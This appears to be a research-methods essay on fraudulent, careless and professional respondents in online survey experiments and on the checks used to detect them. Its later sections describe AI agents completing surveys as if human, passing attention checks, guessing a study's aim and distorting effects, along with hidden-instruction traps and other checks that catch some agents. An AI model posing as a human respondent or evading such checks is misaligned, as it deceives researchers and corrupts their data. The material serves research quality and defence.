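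The published counts show that the real filters did affect the arms differently:

| | Ordinary form | PiXi | PiXi-Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts assigned | 181 | 185 | 192 |
| Dropped for a repeated password | 76 (42%) | 53 (29%) | 64 (33%) |
| Dropped for a weak password or inconsistent answers | 19 (10%) | 14 (8%) | 34 (18%) |
| Dropped for failing the attention check | 15 (8%) | 35 (19%) | 8 (4%) |
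| Analysed | 71 (39%) | 83 (45%) | 84 (44%) |
| Analysed accounts needing over 10¹⁴ guesses | 7% | 14% | 32% |

(The PiXi-Hints column is two accounts short.) The share of accounts dropped for repeated passwords was highest with the ordinary form, as one would expect if the nudge helped some puppets avoid detection. A chi-squared test on these counts gives a statistic of about 7.4 and a p-value of about 0.025, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Puppeteers may also have abandoned the longer PiXi task more often. The *PiXi* paper argues that its significant findings should be reliable because "the noise should be consistent between each group", but these counts are evidence that the noise was not consistent.

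The rule about weak passwords is an even clearer case, because it removed poor outcomes from a study of password strength. It removed more passwords from PiXi-Hints, the arm with the best results, than from any other arm. In the extreme case, if cracking software could guess all 67 removed passwords within a million tries, putting them back would raise the share of passwords that weak from 18% to 36% with the ordinary form, from 11% to 24% with PiXi and from 16% to 40% with PiXi-Hints. PiXi-Hints would then go from second best to worst on that measure.

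Most of the headline result also comes from PiXi-Hints. In counts rebuilt from the published percentages, the difference between PiXi and the ordinary form is not significant (p of about 0.18). The difference between PiXi and PiXi-Hints is significant (p of about 0.008), although the two procedures are nearly identical until people choose a password. The instructions may explain some of this, since they encouraged PiXi-Hints users to pick memorable keywords for later use. But the cleaning also removed quite different accounts from the two arms.

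Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, similarly warn about dropping people who fail a question on whether they took in the treatment. They offer bounds on the outcomes of those who would pass, extending the method behind Lee bounds to experiments with several arms. Lee bounds would be hard to defend here because the treatment may have made some people more likely to be excluded and others less likely. Compared with the ordinary form, PiXi lost fewer accounts to repeated passwords and more to the attention check.

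### Did the puppets hide a real effect?

PiXi probably did change some passwords. In the cleaned data, 39% of people in the two PiXi arms used at least one of their chosen keywords in the password, which is hard to explain unless the procedure influenced them. In the PiXi arm, passwords containing a keyword averaged about 14 characters, compared with 9 for the rest. Some of that gap may be because the people who used keywords were more motivated, but if PiXi affected anyone's password strength, a null result would be false.

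How far the puppets were responsible is much less certain. If the cleaned result is right, adding back 193 accounts that the treatment did not affect should, by a rough calculation, weaken the result for resistance to guessing from a p-value of 0.002 to about 0.02. Adding back all the excluded accounts on the same assumption gives about 0.05. The reported value is 0.466. Chance could account for the difference, but so could a control group with more than its share of puppets using strong passwords. In that case, the puppets would have hidden the effect by making the control group look better, and removing them based on their passwords could have made the nudge look more effective than it was.

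Analysing the flagged accounts separately wouldn't settle the matter. The filter flagged accounts that repeated a password, so it caught a puppeteer with accounts in several arms only when the treatment failed to change the password. Any group chosen that way will show little or no effect, whether or not its members are frauds.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a few people or organisations controlled many of the accounts, but much weaker evidence that these accounts caused a false null. To test that properly, a researcher would need to identify puppets by something the treatment couldn't change, such as a browser identifier recorded before assignment, and then compare the results with and without them.

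Wang and colleagues suggest that unpublished null results may be worth revisiting with better puppet detection. That would be risky with filters like this one, especially if researchers try several and report the one that produces an effect. Wang and colleagues also advise screening people before a study begins, which is safer because a check completed before random assignment cannot depend on the treatment. They recommend it to save money, since ethics rules normally require researchers to pay participants even if their data are poor. They recommend checks at every later stage too, because a puppeteer may automate only part of a task, but excluding people based on those later checks could reintroduce the bias.

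## What has survey research found about fraudulent and professional respondents?

Two teams of political scientists compared experimental results with and without suspect accounts, a test the password experiment could not provide. One team flagged accounts by IP address, which a treatment cannot change. The other also used IP addresses but identified most of its suspects by implausible claims they made about themselves. The suspect accounts reacted only weakly to the treatments, and keeping them in the sample shrank the measured effects. In *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, the political scientist Ryan estimates the reduction across the two papers at perhaps 10–30%.

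A loss of that size could easily hide a modest effect, but not a large one. The two teams' own figures were 13% and 28%, which would reduce power in the earlier example from 81% to about 69% and 53%.

### What suspect accounts did to two experiments

In the summer of 2018, researchers using MTurk began to receive many nonsensical answers, mostly from people outside the US taking surveys meant for Americans. These people hid their location by connecting through a virtual private server (VPS), a rented computer elsewhere. A connection's IP address usually reveals its country and often reveals whether it runs through a VPS.

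One team re-examined 38 MTurk surveys from 2013 to 2018, with nearly 25,000 respondents. All the surveys were meant to recruit only US workers with approval ratings of at least 95%. By late summer 2018, about 20% of respondents had a foreign address or were using a virtual private server. The share had already passed 15% in April 2015, so the problem had existed for years before researchers noticed it.

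In August 2018 the same team ran an experiment in which 576 people judged six individuals from short descriptions. Each description had ten versions, a control and nine treatments. The team flagged 96 respondents (17%). Treatment effects among flagged respondents were about 0.28 times as large as among the others. Including the flagged respondents reduced the effects to about 0.87 times their size among unflagged respondents, but did not change the experiment's conclusions.

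Flagged respondents who used a VPS spent an average of 135 seconds on four questions about US politics, compared with 30 seconds for unflagged respondents. They weren't just clicking at random, and were presumably looking up the answers. They had more trouble with questions that have no answer to look up, such as those about their own party and ideology. These correlated at 0.86 among unflagged respondents, as one would expect of Americans, but at 0.45 among VPS users.

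The other team surveyed 1,503 MTurk workers in June 2020, this time without requiring a high approval rating. The team told respondents that unemployment had fallen from 5.0% to 4.8% in 2016 and inflation from 2.1% to 1.9%, and asked whether each had got better or worse. The wording, chosen at random, mentioned either Barack Obama's presidency or the Republican majority in Congress. People tend to judge the economy more favorably when their own party is in charge. Among unflagged respondents, this effect was 12.5 percentage points for unemployment and 9.1 for inflation.

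This team flagged 579 people, or 39%. About 12% of the sample had foreign, duplicated or blacklisted addresses, and about 30% claimed at least two unlikely things about themselves, such as having an artificial limb and belonging to a gang. Some people showed both signs.

| Experiment | Respondents flagged | Effect among flagged respondents, relative to the rest | Loss of effect in the full sample |
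|---|---|---|---|
| Judging individuals, August 2018 | 17% | 28% | 13% |
| Unemployment and party, June 2020 | 39% | 42% | 20% |
| Inflation and party, June 2020 | 39% | about 20% (not significant) | about a third |

The team's 28% figure is a weighted average of the last two rows. The mixture formula would give losses of 17% and 39% if flagged respondents had ignored the treatments completely. The actual losses were smaller, so the earlier assumption that fraudulent respondents show no effect was too pessimistic for these experiments.

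The losses are probably underestimates, though, because both teams treated everyone they hadn't flagged as genuine. Any bad respondents they missed would have diluted the effects they used as a benchmark. Such respondents can get past screening. When Ryan and a colleague recruited 300 MTurk workers in 2020, they blocked suspicious addresses at the start, but 28 people still gave odd written answers. One named Sunday as the most important meal of the day, and two others submitted the same plagiarised sentence at about the same time, as if one person had the survey open in two windows. The 28 rated a good and a bad campaign advert almost identically, while most respondents rated them very differently.

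### Respondents who try to please

Much of the evidence suggests that fraudulent respondents do not answer at random. Random answers would weaken an effect without pushing it in any direction. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared 62,639 respondents from six sources: a crowdsourcing platform, three panels that anyone can join, and two panels that recruit people by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew called respondents bogus if they reported living abroad, gave several answers unrelated to the question, took the survey more than once, or approved of everything they were asked about. Bogus respondents made up 7% of the crowdsourced sample, compared with an average of 5% on the open panels and 1% on the address-based ones.

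Most bogus respondents passed the usual checks. As an attention check, Pew told respondents to choose "Silver" from a list, and 84% of the bogus ones did. Pew also looked for people who finished in under three minutes, when the median was seven, but 87% of the bogus respondents took longer than that. About three-quarters passed both checks. In the crowdsourced sample, the median time was 701 seconds for bogus respondents and 489 for everyone else.

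Pew Research Center concluded that many bogus respondents were reading the questions and trying hard to give acceptable answers. The definition of bogus partly guarantees this finding, because it includes people who approve of everything and excludes careless people whose random answers happen to look ordinary. But the slow completion times are separate evidence of effort. Pew suggests that some respondents on the crowdsourcing platform and the open panels assume they are doing market research, where the client presumably wants to hear good things about a product.

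Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing regardless of the question, inflates estimates of beliefs that respondents report by agreeing. Researchers have measured it by randomly showing people either a claim or its opposite, for example that the Pope endorsed Donald Trump or that he did not. Accepting the first version expresses the same belief as rejecting the second, so the wording shouldn't matter. In a 2020 survey on Lucid, people endorsed the claims about 15 percentage points more often when the wording let them do so by agreeing. A repeat on the same platform in 2025 found a gap of 12 points. The gap was 5 points on Bovitz–Forthright, a more carefully managed panel.

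On Lucid, acquiescence was strongest among people who said they had postgraduate degrees, whereas decades of research had found educated people the least prone to it. (The original analysis found the expected pattern only because 14 of the 2,055 respondents had their education recorded as −3105.) The Bovitz–Forthright panel, where the company already held a profile of each member, showed no such link with education. The most likely explanation is that many Lucid respondents had invented their degrees and were agreeing with whatever they saw. The pattern was weaker but still present among Lucid respondents who passed every attention check.

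According to the Association for Psychological Science, the CloudResearch team that interviewed suspicious MTurk workers found that these workers also answered yes more often than no, and that 96% used Indian English names for objects in pictures, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The workers also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, an effect called anchoring. People who read English poorly can still react to a number on the screen, so how much a treatment affects fraudulent respondents probably depends on what they have to understand.

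Acquiescence does less harm in a randomised experiment than in a poll, because people who agree with everything raise the averages of both arms equally and so only dilute the effect. But if researchers question only one arm, for example by asking people after a chat whether the AI changed their mind, they will count people who agree with everything as persuaded.

### How carelessness creates false correlations

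Carelessness alone can produce a false correlation like the one between education and acquiescence on Lucid. *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) shows how this happens in psychiatry research. Most people have few symptoms of mania or depression, so honest answers cluster near the bottom of the scale. Someone who ticks boxes at random scores nearer the middle and appears to have more symptoms. If careless respondents also put little effort into a mental task, people with higher symptom scores will seem to perform worse, even if symptoms are unrelated to performance.

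If a share π of the sample is careless, and neither careless nor attentive people show any link between the two measures, the covariance in the combined sample is:

false covariance = π × (1 − π) × difference in symptoms × difference in performance

Each difference is the careless group's average minus the attentive group's. Suppose 15% of respondents are careless, and that they score one standard deviation higher on symptoms and one lower on the task than attentive respondents. The false correlation is then about −0.11. It would be statistically significant in about 20% of studies with 100 people and about 95% of studies with 1,000. A larger sample makes the false finding more likely because it reduces random error but not the bias.

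Zorowitz and colleagues tested this with 386 people from MTurk and Prolific. The participants filled in five questionnaires, each with one item that almost nobody could truthfully endorse. Twenty-two percent gave an impossible or very unlikely answer to at least one of those items. They averaged 10.2 on the mania scale, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Removing them reduced the share of the sample that reached the clinical threshold for mania from 13% to 4%, close to the 5% expected in the general population.

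With everyone included, depression scores correlated with many measures of how people played the game. All of these correlations disappeared when the researchers dropped the flagged 22% of participants. The smaller sample doesn't explain this, because most of the correlations remained when the same number of people were dropped at random. Dropping the 7% who played no better than chance also made little difference. This is a problem because checking performance on the task is the most common way to screen participants in this field.

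Zorowitz and colleagues put similar questions to people with diagnosed depression, who failed them in 22% of 45 sessions, and to healthy volunteers, who failed them in 30% of 20 sessions. This suggests the researchers had not excluded real patients for poor concentration along with the careless respondents, though the groups were small. A second online sample of 393 people, with a different task, produced the same kind of false correlation, but this time screening on task performance was enough to remove it.

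People who tend to favour one end of every scale can have a similar effect even when they answer carefully. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, reanalysed large online studies that had linked psychiatric traits to people's confidence in their own judgements. They found that these links may be largely due to inattention and to people favouring the same end of the scale for both symptom questions and confidence ratings.

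Random assignment spreads careless people evenly across the arms of an AI experiment, which protects the average effect from this problem but not comparisons between kinds of people. Suppose 2% of genuine respondents hold some unusual belief, and 10% of the sample is careless and ticks "yes" to it half the time. Genuine believers then make up 1.8% of the sample and careless "yes" answers 5%, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent believers don't hold the belief. If a chatbot moves genuine believers by ten points and the careless don't react, the measured effect in this group is under three points. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that people with fringe beliefs are hard to persuade.

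### Do professional respondents answer differently?

Professional respondents usually tell the truth about who they are, but practice may change their answers. Researchers had long tried to count them by asking people how many other surveys they took, but those who take many have a reason to understate the number. In 2018 and 2019, one group instead collected the web-browsing records of nearly 3,900 Americans recruited through Facebook adverts, Lucid and the polling company YouGov.

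The researchers counted someone as a professional if they averaged more than 100 visits to survey sites per day online. By that measure, professionals made up 35% of the Lucid sample, 8% of the YouGov sample and 2% of the Facebook sample. More than half of the web pages that Lucid members visited were on survey sites. People willing to sell their browsing history may also be unusually keen on paid surveys, but even after a generous allowance for this, about 20% of the Lucid sample were professionals.

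Professionals' answers looked much like everyone else's. Professionals finished faster, by 7% on Lucid, 13% in the Facebook sample and 19% on YouGov. But they weren't consistently more likely to pick the same option all the way down a grid, and their answers were just as stable when the researchers repeated questions weeks or months later. The finding most relevant to AI studies comes from two experiments within the Lucid survey, which found no difference between professionals and others in how they reacted to the treatment.

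The Facebook sample had only about a dozen professionals, too few to show much. The Lucid sample had several hundred, so it gives better evidence that taking many surveys does not by itself make people ignore a treatment.

The browsing records were less reassuring about repeat participation. In the Lucid sample, 72% of people returned to at least one questionnaire an hour or more after first opening it, as did 27% of the Facebook sample and 15% of the YouGov sample. Some may have been finishing a questionnaire they had started, and survey software may have turned others away, so these returns are at most attempts to repeat a survey. Professionals returned far more often, so the people who take the most surveys also seem the most likely to try the same one twice.

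Familiarity with particular materials matters more than general experience. Chandler and colleagues found smaller effects when people repeated the same tasks, and a study would need about 1.7 times as many participants to make up for the difference. They recommend larger samples, new materials and records of who has taken part before, according to the Association for Psychological Science. New materials are probably the most useful of the three, because a larger sample would detect the smaller effect without restoring its size.

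Repetition doesn't weaken every effect. Another group of researchers ran nine well-known experiments on perception, memory and language twice with the same people, and the effects were no smaller the second time. Someone who has done a reaction-time task before still can't choose to react differently. Political persuasion is closer to the tasks Chandler and colleagues used, since someone who remembers an argument has already had the chance to accept or reject it.

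General experience may even be associated with stronger effects. In the June 2020 experiment on party and the economy, people who reported completing more than 1,000 MTurk jobs reacted slightly more than other unflagged respondents, by 15 points for unemployment and 10 for inflation. They may have read more carefully, or they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would make their answers more trustworthy.

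### Was only 3% of an MTurk sample valid?

In *Too Good to Be True* (2022), Webb and Tangney estimated from a single study of suicidal thoughts that fewer than 3% of their responses came from humans. They recruited 529 participants on MTurk in about 90 minutes and judged only 14 (2.6%) to be valid, though that percentage depends heavily on whom they counted.

Webb and Tangney first removed 193 people who were the wrong age or whose main language wasn't English, 136 who twice failed a quiz on the consent form, and 60 who didn't complete the survey. They then removed 16 for failing attention checks, 47 for finishing in under 20 minutes, and 63 for unusual answers to open questions. Of those removed for age or language, 71 were 25 years old. They got in because MTurk's paid age filter covered ages 18 to 25, while the study was for people aged 18 to 24.

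Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, object that most of these people never took part: 329 did not meet the entry criteria or failed the quiz, and another 44 gave up partway through. A laboratory would not count people it had sent home as invalid participants. Cuskley and Sulik also say that people fail consent quizzes at similar rates in person. The survey took up to 50 minutes, while they recommend a maximum of about 20, and they estimate it paid around $6. *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, another published reply, likewise argues that Webb and Tangney's design choices lowered the quality of their data.

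These objections explain much of the loss, but not all of it. Even without the 373 people who never really took part, only 14 of the remaining 156 (9%) were valid. Most of the later losses came from the time limit and the open questions, which asked participants to write ten sentences about who they were and more about who they would become. Cuskley and Sulik note that "get married" and "buy a car" are natural answers for people in their early twenties. That's true of each phrase alone, but Webb and Tangney reported that several people gave the same series of phrases in the same order, which is harder to explain by age. As with the shared passwords, it is more likely that one person used several accounts or that several people copied the same text.

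Cuskley and Sulik cite recent estimates that about 60% of workers on unfiltered MTurk provide acceptable data. That is far better than 2.6%, but it would still be a serious problem for an experiment. If the other 40% showed no effect, a study would need 2.8 times as many people to recover its lost power. The 2.6% figure doesn't belong in that calculation, because people turned away before random assignment are never in either arm and so can't dilute an effect. Screening them out does take the researcher time and perhaps money.

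### Which findings depend on MTurk?

Respondents who ignore the treatment pull the average effect towards zero, whether they are puppeteers on MTurk or bored students in a laboratory. The false correlations that Zorowitz and colleagues describe also appeared outside MTurk. In their first sample, 27% of MTurk workers and 18% of Prolific members gave impossible or unlikely answers. In the second, recruited after Prolific and CloudResearch had tightened their controls, the overall rate fell to 14%, but the unscreened data still contained false correlations.

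Careless or misleading behaviour is not limited to online workers. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*, Necka, Cacioppo and colleagues (2016) asked 848 MTurk workers and two laboratory groups, 84 people from a university pool and 98 from a community panel, how often they or other participants did things that could spoil a study. The rates were comparable across the three groups. But the laboratory groups were small, and the survey relied on people to report bad behaviour. The MTurk workers had also completed at least 1,000 approved jobs, and they answered in 2014, before the problems of 2018.

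The amount and type of fraud depend much more on the platform and the time. Pew found foreign residents posing as Americans in its crowdsourced sample, but little if any sign of them on the open panels. On MTurk, the share of respondents with suspicious addresses fell from about 20% in August 2018 to 10% in July 2020, after Amazon introduced stricter identity checks. Over the same period, the share claiming at least two unlikely traits rose from 6% to 21%, so a researcher who counted only suspicious addresses would have thought the problem had halved.

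The losses of 13% and 28% are therefore poor guides to what a study on another platform would lose today. They depend on how many accounts were suspect and how strongly those accounts reacted to a few words in a survey question. A worker with weak English may notice the name of a party but fail to follow five rounds of argument with a chatbot, so an AI persuasion study with the same share of such workers could lose more. But having to reply to the chatbot may hold the attention of someone who would have skipped a paragraph. Both experiments also took place before ChatGPT existed, when respondents who couldn't follow the English could not so easily have software write their replies.

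## Which checks catch fraudulent respondents?

No single check catches every fraudulent respondent. Each detects a particular sign, such as a wrong answer, a shared browser or pasted text, and many fraudulent respondents don't show it. Some checks also flag so many genuine people that using those checks makes a study more likely to miss a real effect.

| What the check detects | Typical checks | Who tends to get through |
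|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Attention checks, questions about impossible experiences, completion time | Puppeteers who read carefully, AI agents |
| Shared control of accounts | Browser fingerprints, cookies, duplicate answers | People with several devices |
| False location or identity | IP screening, identity documents, matching to voter records | People using someone else's details |
| AI-assisted answers | Records of pasting and typing, analysis of written answers | People who use AI only for multiple-choice questions |
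| AI agents | Hidden instructions, bot-detection services, analysis of written answers | Different agents for each check |

How well a check works depends on its catch rate, the share of bad respondents it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of genuine respondents it flags. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, argue that anyone who uses software to detect AI-written text must consider both missed cases and false positives. The same applies to every check in the table. The number of people a check removes is not enough to calculate either rate.

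### Inattention

Few researchers have measured both rates on a crowdsourcing platform. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bot Detection*, did so with 162 responses from MTurk workers, who judged social media profiles and explained their decisions in writing. The researchers read the explanations and decided only 46 responses were genuine attempts. They then counted how many genuine and non-genuine responses each check flagged.

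| Check | Bad responses flagged | Genuine responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention check | 87 of 116 (75%) | 18 of 46 (39%) |
| Same question asked twice | 32 of 116 (28%) | 5 of 46 (11%) |
| Time zone does not fit IP address | 65 of 116 (56%) | 18 of 46 (39%) |
| Signs of a hidden IP address | 112 of 116 (97%) | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Repeated IP address | 2 of 116 (2%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |
| Repeated browser fingerprint | 41 of 103 (40%) | 7 of 41 (17%) |
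| reCAPTCHA | 0 of 116 | 0 of 46 |

The attention check was a question about which industry people worked in, with an instruction to ignore the question and pick the option in italics. In a companion survey of Rust programmers, it flagged 21 of 50 genuine respondents. Sixteen of them had picked "Information Technology", probably their real industry.

An attention check with a 39% false positive rate can reduce a study's power. In the earlier example, with 400 accounts per arm, a true effect of five points and 35% fraud, suppose people failed the check at the rates in the table. Dropping everyone who failed would raise the typical estimate from 3.25 to 4.1 points, but power would fall from 45% to 36% because the loss of genuine participants would outweigh the benefit of removing frauds. Power would also fall at the 10% and 55% contamination rates. A team can avoid this loss by running the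 check before random assignment and recruiting until both arms are full.

Completion time doesn't reliably identify fraudulent respondents. On MTurk, the bad responses took 14.3 minutes on average and the genuine ones 20.4, but Pew Research Center's 2020 study found that bogus respondents were often slower.

### Shared control of accounts

A browser fingerprint is the set of settings and device details that a web page can read, and it often stays the same when someone switches accounts. Zhang and colleagues found 48 accounts that shared a fingerprint with at least one other. These fell into 14 groups, so each puppeteer ran about 3.4 accounts on average. Submissions within a group never overlapped in time, as expected if one person was using the accounts in turn. Checks for repeated IP addresses, cookies and worker IDs flagged only four responses each, and two of those came from one genuine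 worker who had probably resubmitted by mistake.

The fingerprint check was probably right to flag the seven "genuine" responses. The respondents had made a reasonable effort, but they shared a browser with other accounts. Someone running several accounts can still answer carefully, so the actual false positive rate may be close to zero, though two people who share a computer would also match.

If the fingerprint check flags no genuine participants and catches 40% of the frauds, it raises power in the running example from 45% to 51%. That is higher than the power with the attention check, even though the attention check catches nearly twice as many frauds. A team can also record fingerprints before random assignment, which avoids post-treatment exclusion.

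Duplicate answers also suggest that one person controls several respondents, but whether they appear depends on what that person writes. Pinzón, Koundinya and colleagues (2024), in *AI-powered fraud and the erosion of online survey integrity*, ran two surveys of California farmers in 2023, each partly through public links. In the first, many answers from the public links were formal, repetitive or copied from the survey itself. Reading the answers was enough to confirm that 30% of the public-link responses were fraudulent.

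In the second survey, which began two months later, the written answers sounded more natural, and many people left every written question blank. By reading the answers, the researchers confirmed only 10% of the public-link responses as fraudulent, although the survey probably attracted a lot of fraud. They then emailed respondents asking them to repeat details they had given three to six months earlier, and some fraudsters could do so.

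### False location or identity

People who falsely claim to live in an eligible country usually hide their IP address with a virtual private network (VPN), but so do many people who want privacy. That explains at least some of the 83% false positive rate on MTurk. Of the responses flagged there for a hidden address, 75% were bad, compared with 72% of the whole sample, so the check was hardly better than picking at random. Zhang and colleagues could recover the address behind the VPN for only 13 participants, five in India and eight in the US.

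Error rates also vary between samples, so a false positive rate from one platform is a poor guide to the rate on another. MinFraud, a commercial service that scores how risky an IP address looks, flagged 83% of the genuine MTurk respondents but only 16% of the genuine Rust programmers. Yet Pinzón and colleagues rank the same score among their best indicators.

A stricter check is to ask respondents for their name and address and look for them in official records. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a study for Pew Research Center, compared this check with two other screens on one sample of 11,114 Americans from November 2024. Pew obtained the sample from Lucid through CloudResearch, which also makes one of the screens.

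The first screen was four trap questions about things almost nobody could truthfully claim, such as having visited the International Space Station. Ten percent of respondents said they had. The second was CloudResearch's Sentry, an automated system that asks a few questions and inspects the person's device before the survey begins. The third kept only people whose details matched a commercial file of US voters. Nobody was turned away, so Mercer could apply each screen to the same answers.

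| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Extra support for an immigration option when listed first (points) | 9 | 4 | 5–10, depending on group | 14 |
| Registered voters who said they voted | 84% | 87% | 87% | 85% |
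| Harris's lead over Trump (points) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Voter-file matching made the data worse because it excluded the half of the sample who declined to give a name and address, and they were mostly good respondents. Only 3% of them said yes to nearly everything, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details and 12% of those whose details matched a voter. So the matching itself seems to have removed bad respondents at no higher a rate than good ones. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

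Trap questions and prescreening helped by similar amounts, but prescreening kept 37% fewer people. Of those who failed prescreening, 70% had given a poor written answer, or about a third of the whole sample. Only 12% gave a problematic written answer in the survey itself. The questions were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but prescreening may well have failed many genuine people. The results also make the trap questions look somewhat more effective than they were, because removing people who say yes to implausible things was bound to reduce the number who say yes to everything. Respondents' weaker tendency to choose the first-listed option is better evidence that the trap questions worked.

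Screening also moved the election estimates away from the actual result, a Trump win by about two points. Pew Research Center thinks that bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner. Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and the bogus Trump voters happened to offset them. Matching a known benchmark therefore does not prove that a sample is clean.

### AI-assisted answers

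Participants who get help from a language model usually move text between windows. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded typing, pasting and tab switching in surveys of 250 people on Prolific and MTurk. They concluded that browser records, especially of copying and pasting, are a relatively reliable sign of AI use. But they could not independently verify which answers were AI-written, or distinguish participants who had submitted a model's answer from those who had only used a model to correct the grammar of their own, who may have answered honestly.

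Blocking paste reduced AI use on MTurk, but the quality of the data fell. Perhaps some people who could not paste an AI's answer typed a careless one instead.

Prolific sells researchers an automated "authenticity check" that looks at more than 15 types of behaviour. According to Prolific's *What is an authenticity check?*, it has a false positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of the people it flags really did use outside help. These figures come from the company's own tests, and precision depends on how common AI use is:

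precision = (catch rate × share using AI) / (catch rate × share using AI + false positive rate × share not using AI)

Both figures can be right only if at least 31% of the tested responses involved AI. If only 5% of participants in a study use AI, precision is at most 90%. If 1% do, it is at most 63%, so more than a third of the people flagged would not have used AI.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study in which the company's checker correctly identified all 125 test surveys. Even a checker that misses 1% of cases would have about a 28% chance of a perfect score on a test of this size.

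Software that judges the text alone does worse, partly because survey answers are short. NORC cites a detector that was up to 100% accurate on a question its developers had tuned it for but performed poorly on others, so a team with a new question would have to build its own detector. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) proposes judging all of a respondent's answers together, which gives the software more evidence. The paper also treats answers revised by AI, answers written by AI and surveys completed by an AI agent as separate problems.

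### AI agents

Attention checks hardly ever catch AI agents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) ran an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini through 20 attention checks, 300 times each. It failed ten of the 6,000 trials. It never claimed an impossible experience such as a trip to the moon, so trap questions like Pew's would not catch it either. Some researchers try to expose AI with tasks that are easy for software but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, but the agent declined 97.7% of them.

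Attention checks can therefore increase the share of agents in a sample. Suppose that 5% of participants are agents and the rest are genuine. If 99.8% of the agents pass, as in Westwood's trials, and 61% of the genuine participants pass, as on MTurk, agents make up 8% of those who remain.

To save time, Westwood generated the answers in these trials without using a survey page. The pass rate is therefore evidence about the agent's answers, but researchers can't use it to judge whether typing or device records would have revealed the agent.

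Westwood also tested how an agent would affect an experiment, using a well-known public opinion study in which people read about a possible US military strike on another country and said whether they supported it. They supported a strike less when the country was a democracy. When asked afterwards what the study was about, the agent guessed correctly in 85% of trials with a democratic target and 96% of trials with a non-democratic one. It supported a strike 57% of the time when the country was not a democracy and 23% when it was. This gap of 34 points was 22.2 points larger than in the original study and 24.4 points larger than in a later replication.

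If such agents made up 10% of a sample, the effect measured in the replication would rise from about 9 points to about 12, by the mixture formula. They would therefore make a false null less likely and a false positive more likely. If the same share of agents ignored the treatment instead, the measured effect would fall to about 8 points.

Westwood interprets the result as a machine version of the human wish to please researchers. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the agent could have guessed the purpose correctly and still answered for another reason, such as an exaggerated idea of how Americans think about democracies. Both findings were published years before the model was tested, so its training data may have included them. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent exceeded the human result by only three points. It is hard to predict from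 these two cases how large the distortion would be in a new study of AI persuasion.

AI agents can pass attention checks that use pictures, sometimes without seeing the pictures. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built a survey with one attention check in text and another that required choosing between two images. Three small language models that cannot see images passed both every time, because web pages attach written labels to pictures. When the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless ones, success on the image check dropped towards the 50% expected from guessing. Of three models that can process images, two never finished the survey, but the third finished and still did well on the image check. Meaningless labels are therefore a useful defence against some agents, but probably a temporary one.

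*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of checks aimed at agents. The researchers had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each and applied 16 pass-or-fail checks. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine.

| Check | Agents caught in every run | Share of all 360 runs caught |
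|---|---|---|
| Checkbox that people cannot see | 1 of 9 | 59% |
| Hidden instruction on the feedback page | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| reCAPTCHA | 2 of 9 | 34% |
| Record of attempts to paste | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Question about whether the respondent used AI | 0 of 9 | 6% |
| Cloudflare, a service that blocks automated traffic | 0 of 9 | 0% |

The hidden instruction, reCAPTCHA and the paste record caught different agents, and a team that used all three would have caught all 360 runs. The combination is unlikely to stay perfect, because it is easy to find one that works after seeing the results, and other agents would fail different checks. The results cover only agents, so they don't show how many genuine people the combination would flag.

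Rilla and colleagues report that written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. They used software to turn each text into 1,024 numbers and measured the distance between the average agent and the average person:

distance = √(sum of (difference in averages)² / variance, over all the numbers describing an answer)

The typical distance between agents and people was 16 to 21 for written answers, depending on the type of agent, and far smaller for the other measures. But the formula adds up differences across all the numbers in a measure, and a written answer is represented by 1,024 numbers, while a rating or a completion time is only one. If agents and people differ by half a standard deviation on every number, the distance is 0.5 for a rating and 0.5 × √1,024 = 16 for a written answer. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much better written answers separate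 agents from people.

The difference in the texts is still real, since a random group of forty people would typically differ from the human average by only about 5. But a difference between averages does not guarantee that a researcher can classify one respondent from a few short answers. Rilla and colleagues recommend collecting written answers, and these are probably the most useful data to collect because researchers can also search them for duplicates and reread them later.

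### Who is wrongly excluded?

Genuine respondents also fail checks. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns that instructions hidden in white text can catch people who use dark mode or assistive technology such as screen readers. Checks on typing speed or on whether someone leaves the page wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Removing image labels would also shut out blind participants, who rely on them. NORC says people with little digital experience, unstable broadband or unusual patterns of answers can also be wrongly flagged.

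Stricter checks can also exclude some groups of real respondents. Westwood warns that complex puzzles meant to stop agents may exclude people with less education and those whose first language isn't English. Voter-file matching removes people who aren't registered to vote or don't want to share their address.

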